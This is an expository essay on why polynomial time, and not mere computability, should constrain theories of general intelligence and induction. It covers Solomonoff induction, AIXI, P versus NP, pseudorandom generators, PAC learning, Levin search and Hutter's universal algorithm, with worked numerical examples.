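# Polynomial time as a constraint on theories of general intelligence and induction

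## Background: ideal induction, computability and polynomial time

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from past sunrises to tomorrow's, or from ten thousand labelled photographs to an unlabelled one. Most methods of induction suit one kind of problem, but a general theory of induction is meant to cover every kind. The best known is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it from prediction to action with AIXI, a definition of an ideally intelligent agent. No computer can run either one. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, set a much stricter standard than whether a computer can run a method at all. They usually want its running time to stay below a fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or cube, and they call this polynomial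 time.

### Predicting the next symbol

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any inductive problem is essentially a sequence prediction problem. Predicting whether the next raven will be black is already one. Classification becomes one when the learner reads a list of labelled examples, then a new example, and must predict its label.

At each step, the learner gives a probability to every possible next symbol, based on the symbols it has read so far. The usual score is log loss, which is log2(1/p) bits if the learner gave probability p to the symbol that arrived. The loss is 0 bits if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2, and 10 bits if p was 1/1,024. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) calls this quantity surprise, its other common name. Since probabilities multiply along a sequence, losses add, and the total loss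 on a string x is log2(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the learner gave to the whole string.

Data alone do not determine what to predict, so a learner has to start with some preference among rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A function maps the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range, and a learner who has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11 must predict where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess 0, because leaving every number unchanged is the simple rule. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, fits the observations just as well and gives 9.

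Solomonoff's preference is for short programs. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other if someone gives it the right program. Then the universal probability of a string x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where length is in bits, and where a program counts only if cutting bits off its end would stop it from printing x. This is the probability that the computer prints x if its program comes from tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half as much. The sum cannot exceed 1. No program in it is the beginning of another, so each one can claim its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, of length 2^(−length(p)), and no two stretches overlap. (This is Kraft's inequality.) To predict, the learner compares M(x followed by 1) with M(x followed by 0).

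M can also be written as a mixture over sources, which is more convenient for proofs. A source is any computable probability distribution over sequences, such as a fair coin, a biased coin or the digits of π. If K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ, the mixture ξ(x) is the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) over all sources. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, although M sums over deterministic programs and ξ sums over sources that can be random.

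### The error bound

The case for Solomonoff induction rests on a guarantee whose proof takes two lines. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

log2(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + K(μ).

The left side is the mixture's total loss on x, and the right side is the loss of a predictor that uses the true source μ from the start, plus the length of the source's description. The mixture's excess loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits on every string, of any length. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best rule in a comparison class. The same two-line argument holds if a computable prediction method replaces μ, so the mixture also has bounded regret against any single computable method.

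This happens even in a mixture of two sources. Suppose one source always outputs 1 and has a 10-bit description, so it gets weight 1/1,024, and the other is a fair coin, which gets the remaining weight. Suppose also that the observed sequence is all ones.

| Ones seen so far | Probability of another 1 | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Fair coin's total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5005 | 0 | 0 |
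| 5 | 0.515 | 4.96 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 9.00 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.985 | 9.96 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 9.999 | 20 |
| 100 | almost 1 | just under 10 | 100 |

For the first several symbols, the mixture predicts much as the coin does. Around the tenth, the evidence has offset the simple rule's 10-bit handicap, and the rule begins to dominate the mixture's predictions. The total loss never reaches 10 bits. With a random source, the mixture still loses something at every step, as does every other predictor. Over 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four, a predictor that uses the true bias has an expected loss of about 811 bits. If the coin's description takes 50 bits, the mixture's expected loss is at most about 861 bits.

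Solomonoff's own version of the bound, which according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* came fourteen years after the theory, limits squared error. The expected sum of the squared gaps between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most about 0.69 · K(μ). Because this sum is finite, the gap must tend towards zero.

K(μ) depends on which universal computer one fixes at the start. Changing computers changes K(μ) by at most a constant, the length of a translating program, but nothing in the theory keeps that constant small. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of computer makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

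The other qualification is that any real predictor can only approximate the mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study how the guarantee changes for a predictor whose expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from the mixture itself, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. The added squared error is only of order η when averaged over sources according to their weights. For an individual source μ it can be of order η · 2^K(μ), and they prove that this is tight for infinitely many sources. For η = 0.01 and K(μ) = 20, that is on the order of 10,000. Their construction makes the predictions worse only after an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability. This adds little to the average error, but the error is large for one source that always produces that opening.

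### AIXI

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff induction. After each action by the agent, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, it could use ordinary decision theory and pick the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it also chooses optimally afterwards. AIXI follows that rule but replaces the unknown true environment with a Solomonoff-style mixture over all computable environments. In the notation of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), after a history h it takes the action a with the largest Q*(h, a), the expected reward from taking a and then acting optimally in the mixture.

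The guarantee for prediction carries over only partly to agents. A predictor sees the next symbol even after a bad forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes it very likely that leaving a room is fatal, it may never leave. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results of this kind, which show that AIXI never comes to act optimally under some universal priors. AIXI is still a common reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence defined as expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

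### Computable, uncomputable and polynomial

A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input, and uncomputable otherwise. The standard uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a program H could do this, then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and halting if H outputs no. When D is run on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

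Solomonoff's mixture has the same problem. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print x, and a program that has run for a billion steps without printing x might print it on the next step. One can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight when it prints x. The running total approaches M(x) from below, but, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, one can never tell how far away it still is.

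Computability is a weak requirement. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could search every line of play to the end, but Rathmanner and Hutter point out that there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. The usual stricter requirement is polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on inputs of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n.

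| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^n | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

At a billion steps per second, the middle entry of the last row takes 13 days and the right-hand entry takes 40 trillion years. At n = 10, n³ and 2^n are nearly equal, so small demonstrations are poor evidence about growth.

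Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "practical", because an algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use. Theorists keep the definition because a polynomial-time program that calls another one as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time, and because the class stays the same across ordinary models of a computer. Some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2^√n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n but grows far more slowly than 2^n.

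### P, NP and what "hard" means

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime is in P. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time program can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program given the 300 names has only 44,850 pairs to check, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

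A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this with reductions, which efficiently translate one problem into another. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that translate into one another this way, including finding large groups of mutual friends and colouring a map with three colours, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does.

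The P versus NP question was still open in December 2026, although AI systems had settled many related questions that year. In October OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying a list of conditions at once. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, the reported running times would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast running time must grow in the worst case, but would not put 3-SAT in P. In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow argues that their proofs supply no technique strong enough to settle the original question. Because that question is open, a proof that an inductive task is NP-hard rules out an efficient algorithm only on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which Fortnow and most other complexity theorists believe.

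Learning algorithms often use random bits, so the fair standard for them is randomised polynomial time, which requires a correct answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer quickly makes the chance of error negligible. For example, a program can test whether a complicated algebraic expression is identically zero by plugging in random numbers from a large enough range. If the expression is not identically zero, the result will very probably be nonzero. Below, "tractable" means solvable in polynomial time with randomness allowed.

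These results concern the worst case, and an NP-hard problem may still be easy on nearly every input that arises in practice. For example, if a coin toss decides whether each pair of points in a large graph is linked, the graph almost certainly contains four points that are all linked to each other. Those four points need four colours, so a program that always answers "not 3-colourable" is nearly always right on such graphs, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Large individual instances can also be solved. Eurasia Review reports that in 2004 researchers proved that a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden was the shortest possible, using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine.

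Average-case hardness means that a problem is hard on typical inputs drawn from some distribution, normally a samplable one, whose inputs a randomised polynomial-time program can produce. This is often the more relevant notion for induction, because data come from some process and there is no reason to expect that process to produce worst-case inputs. Nobody has shown that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, list this among the field's basic open questions.

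### Short descriptions, with and without a clock

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has a tiny K, because a short program can print 1 a million times. A string of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. In general, fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

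K is uncomputable, by an argument that Bédard traces to Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase is paradoxical because it describes that number in nineteen syllables. Similarly, if a program could compute K, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with K above a million and print it. That longer program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's K being above a million.

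Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Without the time limit, it is ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). For example, x might record, for each map in a long list, whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours. If a short rule generates the list, a short program can produce x by trying every colouring, so K(x) is small. But that program takes exponential time, and for a modest t nobody knows a program much shorter than x that outputs it within t steps. Unlike K, K^t is computable, because one can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps each, but for an n-bit string that means running roughly 2^n programs.

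Goldberg and colleagues conclude that K alone is not an adequate foundation for a theory of efficient learning. A predictor cannot use a short description that takes longer than the age of the universe to decompress. Useful theorems also fail when computation time is limited. For example, without time limits, x contains as much information about y as y does about x, up to a small error, but the time-bounded version does not hold in general.

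### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Inverting means finding any input that gives the observed output. The usual candidate is multiplication. A laptop can multiply two random 1,000-digit primes in an instant, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Most cryptography needs one-way functions to exist, and if P = NP, they don't. Even then, codes that are breakable in theory would not necessarily be broken in practice, as the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios in a report that appeared in Ya Libnan as *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). It is unknown whether one-way functions must exist if P ≠ NP, because the hard inputs could be too rare or too difficult to generate.

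Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long pseudorandom string, which no polynomial-time test can distinguish from true coin tosses. A short, fast program containing the seed produces the string, so its K and K^t are both small, even though no efficient observer can find its structure.

### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984 as a model of learning from examples that includes a requirement of efficiency. An unknown rule labels each input 0 or 1. The learner receives random inputs with their labels and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. An efficient learner does so in time polynomial in the input length, the size of the rule, 1/ε and 1/δ. Goldberg and colleagues call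 a learner proper if its hypothesis always belongs to the class of rules under study, and improper otherwise. An efficient improper learner may output any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate.

Suppose the rule is a conjunction of conditions on 100 possible words, such as "the message is spam if it contains *prize* and does not contain *meeting*". The learner starts with all 200 possible conditions and removes each one that some spam message violates. Together, the remaining conditions fit all the data, and the learner finds them in one pass through the examples.

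A standard calculation shows that (1/ε) · (ln H + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough, where H is the number of rules in the class. Here H is about 3^100, so 95% accuracy with 99% confidence takes about 2,300 examples. The formula applies to any finite class, provided the learner finds a rule that fits the examples, and the only property of the class it uses is its size. The number of Boolean circuits with s gates is large, but its logarithm is only a little larger than s, so a modest amount of data is enough to determine any efficiently computable rule to the desired accuracy. The formula does not include the time needed to find a circuit that agrees with the data. The learner could find a conjunction by crossing out conditions, but for circuits in general the obvious method is to try them all.

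Solomonoff induction is an extreme case of the same gap between data and time. It needs very little data, with an excess loss of at most one bit for each bit of the source's description, but it needs unlimited computation. This bound compares the mixture with every computable source, including sources that no fast learner could follow. A weaker standard could either compare the learner only with predictors that run in polynomial time, or accept its probabilities if they pass every polynomial-time test. The question is then which inductive methods still work when both the learner and the test of its success have to run in polynomial time.

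## The conceptual argument: why efficiency and not computability in principle

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that running time matters to the theory of induction as well as to engineers, even when a method of induction is sound. He grants that efficiency is irrelevant to whether one fact determines another, but argues that it often matters to whether a fact explains anything.

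### The lookup table

In principle, a computer could converse as people do. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging very little information, and Aaronson sets a generous upper limit of 10^20 bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each one, what a certain person would say next. A program that looked up its replies in this table would converse exactly as that person does. The table is finite, so the program is computable, whatever human minds are like. Any obstacle to machine conversation must therefore lie outside computability theory.

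The table would need more than 2^(10^20) entries, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A sceptic can therefore still claim that any program able to pass for a person needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson thinks this claim is coherent, but he sees no compelling evidence for it and little hope of proving it, since nobody can prove even that P ≠ NP. He credits Gil Kalai with a variant in which an efficient program exists, but finding it takes exponential resources.

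The argument also applies to induction. Every prediction task of limited length has a table of the right answers, so some computable predictor trivially succeeds. A theory of induction has to explain how a learner far smaller than the table makes good predictions. Kalai's variant resembles learning theorists' worry that a small, fast predictor may exist even though no fast procedure can find it.

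### Knowing the consequences of what one knows

Most formal accounts of knowledge assume that people know every logical consequence of what they know. Anyone who knew the rules of chess would then know whether White can force a win. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Bayesian theories have the same problem, because consistent probabilities give every theorem a probability of 1. Solomonoff's mixture assumes even more, since its probabilities depend on the output of every program.

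Aaronson borrows an example from Robert Stalnaker. Many people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591 by working out 40² − 3², but most of them would be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1,591, even though the answer is the same fact. Aaronson suggests thinking of knowledge as a fast method for answering a whole family of questions. There is a known fast method for multiplying but not for factoring, so a person can have the first kind of knowledge without the second.

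This can help because a few basic skills, freely combined, do not add up to omniscience again. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple functions, including addition and multiplication, and some rules for building new ones, such as feeding the output of one function into another and repeating a function a limited number of times. The functions built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. An agent who had mastered all of them would be superhuman, but still could not factor large numbers if factoring cannot be done in polynomial time.

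Aaronson himself points out gaps in this account. Deciding whether 432,150 is composite is hard if one treats it as a question about arbitrary large numbers, but trivial if one notices the final 0. So what a person knows also depends on which family of questions they recognise a given question as belonging to. He considers this problem solved only in the limit where questions grow without bound.

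### Hume, Occam and grue

David Hume asked how past observations can justify any belief about future ones. If 500 ravens have all been black, why expect the next to be black? The usual modern answer is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, but that leaves open what "simple" means and why simple hypotheses should be right. Aaronson thinks PAC learning makes real progress on both questions.

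The proof of the sample bound shows how simplicity makes a good fit count as evidence. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, so if the class contains H rules, the chance that at least one bad rule fits them all is at most H · (1 − ε)^m. With 2^100 rules, an ε of 5% and 1,500 examples, that is about one in 2,000. Restricting the class to rules with short descriptions keeps H small, because there are few short descriptions. If the learner instead allows every possible colouring of the ravens, some rule will fit whatever happens, so a good fit is no evidence that the rule will hold for new ravens.

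For infinite classes, such as all intervals on a line, the VC dimension replaces the number of rules. It is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. A class is learnable from a finite sample, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

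So the theorem gives Hume a conditional answer. If the true rule belongs to a small enough class, any rule in the class that fits enough data will probably keep working. The theorem does not show that the world obeys rules of this kind. In *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, Aaronson calls the simplicity of the universe an article of faith.

The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the test cases. This is a precise version of "the future resembles the past", which Hume wanted someone to justify. Aaronson calls this assumption the theorem's most serious drawback. The assumption fits a student who crams for an exam with last year's questions, but not Einstein, who predicted phenomena unlike any yet observed. Solomonoff induction does without it but needs a prior over sources. Aaronson describes the trade-off as one between assuming a distribution over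 hypotheses, as Bayesians do, and assuming one over data, as PAC learners do.

Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle concerns what makes a hypothesis simple. Let "grue" mean green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" the reverse. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis, but for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the complicated term. Solomonoff induction has the same difficulty, because how simple a hypothesis is depends on the choice of universal computer.

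Aaronson replies that a change of vocabulary lengthens descriptions by a constant amount or a modest factor. It does not change whether the length grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem, unless one language can express things that the other cannot. Someone who had never heard of differential equations, for example, could use Newton's mechanics only through an enormous table of solutions. Grue therefore matters less as problems get larger. This argument is right for large problems, but the emerald problem is tiny, and the argument does not settle what colour to expect in 2030. Aaronson agrees that vocabulary could matter for a problem that small.

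### A sequence on which two standards disagree

With a secure pseudorandom generator, the gap between the data and the time a learner needs is about as large as possible.

Suppose a generator expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its code takes 3,000 bits. The learner sees the output one bit at a time, but not the seed. Solomonoff's sum includes a 3,256-bit program that consists of the generator's code followed by the right seed. This program contributes 2^(−3,256) to the probability of the sequence, so Solomonoff's total log loss is at most 3,256 bits. Each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. Once the sequence is a few thousand bits long, the program with the right seed dominates the mixture, which then predicts nearly all of the remaining 997,000 bits correctly.

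No polynomial-time predictor can do noticeably better than guessing on a secure generator's output. On a million true coin tosses, guessing has a total loss of a million bits. Any predictor has less than a one-in-a-million chance of beating that by more than 20 bits, because its probabilities for all the possible strings must sum to 1, so it can favour only a small fraction of them. If a fast predictor regularly saved more than 20 bits on the generator's output, adding up its loss would be a fast test for telling the output from coin tosses. By definition, a secure generator passes every such test. The obvious slow method is to try all of the roughly 10^77 seeds, which would take more than 10^51 years at a billion billion seeds per second.

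A learner that gives each next bit a probability of 1/2 has a regret of nearly a million bits compared with the best computable predictor, which is about as bad as possible. But its probabilities pass every polynomial-time test, as long as nobody chooses the test after learning the seed. Whether it counts as a good learner therefore depends on which standard we use.

The conflict remains even if the comparison is limited to fast predictors, because a program that contains the seed is fast and predicts every bit. Such a program is hard to find, and limiting how long a program may run does not limit how long the search for it may take. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that for a seed of k bits, the output has a time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of at most k plus a constant, yet nearly the maximum possible entropy for an observer limited to polynomial time.

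This argument depends on secure generators existing, which nobody has proved. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) describes five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995. In the first, Algorithmica, P equals NP, so a fast learner could recover the seed and the two standards would agree about the sequence. One-way functions, and so secure generators, exist only in the last two, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, and most complexity theorists think we live in one of those. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not directly break any encryption in use, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

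### Why the line is at polynomial time

The example needs a line between fast and slow, and theorists nearly always draw it at polynomial time. The usual justification is the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which Cobham and Jack Edmonds both wrote about in 1965. It combines two claims, neither of which is a theorem. The first is that the problems people can feasibly solve are roughly those with polynomial-time algorithms. The second is that the choice of machine makes little difference to which problems those are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states the second claim as the assumption that no physical system at a human scale has an exponential speed advantage over a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer theorists use to state their results.

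A tighter limit, such as quadratic time, would not be closed under composition. If one program takes n² steps and passes n² bits of output to another quadratic program, the pair can take n⁴ steps. A tighter limit would also depend on the hardware. Checking whether a string reads the same backwards takes about n² steps on a Turing machine with one tape and about n steps on one with two. Polynomial-time programs combined in this way still run in polynomial time, and adding a tape does not change which problems can be solved in polynomial time. A looser limit, such as computability, would not distinguish finding a solution from checking one, and the seed example depends on that distinction.

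Cobham's list of functions is further evidence that the class is natural, though a critic could say that he built polynomial growth into it by including a starting function that squares the length of a number. Aaronson reports that Daniel Leivant, and separately Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook, later found definitions of the same class that don't build in polynomial growth.

### Objections to the line

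By this definition, an algorithm that takes n^100 steps is tractable and one that takes 1.00000001^n steps is not, although the second is far faster on any input of ordinary size. The defence of the definition is empirical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, further work has brought the exponent below 7 and the constant factor below 1,000 for all but very few of the problems known to be in P. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and Aaronson lists it among the questions he would like philosophers to take up.

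A good growth rate doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is practical, because constant factors can still make it too slow. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps for n variables, which is fewer than 2^(εn) for every fixed ε above 0 once n is large enough. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large the formulas must be. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the proved bound for Anthropic's version overtakes the best earlier algorithms at about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower that to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the visible universe.

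The same episode also supports using a coarse boundary like polynomial time. The refuted hypothesis concerned the exact form of the exponent, and its refutation did not change what is known about which problems are in P. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the lower bounds based on that hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990.

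A more philosophical objection is that minds are finite, and theorems about growth rates imply nothing about any particular finite size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board takes perhaps 10^60 steps, which is a constant, and so is the work of trying every 256-bit seed. The objection is logically correct, but Aaronson answers that growth rates have been a good guide so far, and that people who reject a conclusion drawn from them should say what they believe instead. Here they would have to believe that there is a shortcut for 256-bit seeds. That is possible, but it is a specific claim that cryptographers can investigate. The estimate that trying every seed would take 10^51 years also does not rely on asymptotics.

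Quantum computers are the one likely exception to the claim about machines. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring, while the best known classical method takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-bit number. Counting quantum algorithms as efficient changes which problems are feasible, but the argument still holds. A generator that relied on factoring would no longer be secure, but the general quantum attack on other designs is a faster search, which still needs about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit seed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, brains are probably too large and too warm to benefit from quantum computation.

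For a theory of induction, the most serious objection is that typical instances may be easy. The proof that Tetris is NP-hard, for example, does not cover the random sequences of blocks that players get. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) calls the present situation "Optiland", in which AI and other advances deliver most of the practical benefits of P = NP while codes stay unbreakable. This objection does not apply to the seed example, because a secure generator is hard to predict for nearly every seed and anyone can produce its output with little computation. But this does not imply that weather, language or other people's behaviour is hard to predict in the same way, and no theorem establishes how often ordinary data resemble a generator's output.

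Finally, some problems take exponential time only in one quantity, which may be small. Suppose we want to know whether k guards, standing where corridors end or meet, can watch all n corridors of a building. Any unwatched corridor needs a guard at one of its two ends, so an algorithm can pick one, try each end, and repeat. This takes about 2^k · n steps, or a billion for ten guards and a million corridors, even though the general problem is NP-hard. Theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable, and some cognitive scientists prefer this standard for theories of the human mind. In the generator example, the parameter is the length of the seed. A 20-bit seed leaves about a million possibilities, which a laptop can check in moments, but a 256-bit seed leaves about 10^77. A learner can rely on this kind of tractability only where something keeps the parameter small, and whoever chooses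 the seed can make it as long as they like.

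## Algorithms that make universal induction computable, and what they cost

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are definitions that don't give a computer a procedure to run. Since the 1970s, researchers have found several procedures that run on ordinary computers and provably do almost as well as any competitor. Here "almost" usually means "up to a constant", and the constants are enormous.

### How uncomputable the ideals are

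A program can approximate some uncomputable functions but not others. A function is limit computable if a program can output an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that any ideal model of learning should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could even approximate it.

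Solomonoff induction does meet it. Running all programs in parallel gives totals that approach M(x) from below. But a prediction depends on the ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as the programs run. Suppose that after a day, programs with a total weight of 3/1,024 have printed x followed by 1, and programs with a total weight of 1/1,024 have printed x followed by 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 75%. If an 8-bit program, with weight 4/1,024, now prints x followed by 0, the estimate drops to 37.5%. The estimates converge, but they never give a reliable upper or lower bound on their limit.

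Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. AIXI could take either, but no finite calculation can establish that the two values are equal, so an algorithm's guesses at the best action may switch back and forth forever. The other reason is that the original formula for reward over an unlimited future assumes that the agent survives forever, which no finite calculation can confirm either. Leike and Hutter get a limit computable version by using a different formula and an agent that only has to come within some small ε of the best expected reward.

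No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture, M. If one could, another program could call it at each step and print a symbol to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M's probability for the first n symbols would then be at most 2^(−n), which shrinks towards zero. But the printed sequence is computable, so by dominance M's probability for it can never fall below some fixed positive number, which is a contradiction.

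### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to search through all programs without knowing which ones work or how long they take. It applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs the programs side by side, so it doesn't get stuck on one that never stops. It gives a program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the total time, and by Kraft's inequality these fractions add up to at most 1. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that if some program of length l finds a solution and checks it in t steps, the whole search finishes within 2^l · t steps.

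Suppose the program takes 1,000 steps and the computer does a billion steps per second.

| Length of the program | Steps for Levin search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^9 | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 10^18 | 36 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^33 | 4 × 10^16 years |

The guarantee is still strong, because the factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the input. On large inputs, Levin search therefore takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program. If P = NP, for example, then Levin search already finds solutions to solvable 3-SAT problems in polynomial time.

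For induction, the learner can search for a program that prints the data so far and then see what it prints next. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, considers a source with a short description, about 400 bits. To find such a program, Levin search would need about 2^400 times the running time of the solution, which Özkural points out is impossible in the observed universe.

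The standard remedy, which Solomonoff suggested, is to reuse parts of earlier solutions. If an earlier solution supplies m bits of the program that the learner needs next, the search becomes up to 2^m times faster. Özkural's system solved six simple problems in 245 seconds with reuse and 7,150 seconds without. The largest speed-up was on x⁴, which the system computed by squaring a number twice. It finished that problem 272 times faster, close to the factor of 2^8 = 256 expected from knowing eight bits of the program in advance.

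*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports a more striking case with a system called OOPS. It first spent about a third of a day learning to print k ones followed by k twos. Within a few more days it had found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs is moved between pegs. It solved every case up to 30 discs, the largest of which takes about a billion moves. Both systems needed a person to choose a helpful series of tasks. Reusing earlier solutions also doesn't help a learner that faces a fresh random seed, because old seeds contain no information about new ones.

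### The fastest algorithm for everything

Many problems have no quick check. Someone who suggests a chess move, for example, can't easily show that it is the best one. Hutter's 2002 algorithm covers any problem with a formal specification, because it replaces checking with proof. It does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any which show that some program p solves the problem and that its running time on an input x never exceeds some bound t_p(x).
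- It spends another 10% working out what these bounds come to for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound found so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, until a program finishes.

For every program p that has such a proof, the total running time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. On large inputs, then, the algorithm is usually only about five times slower than the best provable bound. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. If there is a method that takes about n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm is already about that fast on large enough tables, although nobody has discovered the method.

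Hutter's algorithm adds a huge constant, c_p, to the running time. If the proof is L bits long, c_p is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², times an unspecified factor. For L = 1,000, which is about two lines of text, that is about 10^309 steps even if the unspecified factor is 1. Levin search instead multiplies the running time by a huge number. Addition is better in theory, because the added term stops mattering as inputs grow. In practice, Hutter's algorithm would just run the slow program it started with, because it wouldn't find its first useful proof until long after anyone needed an answer.

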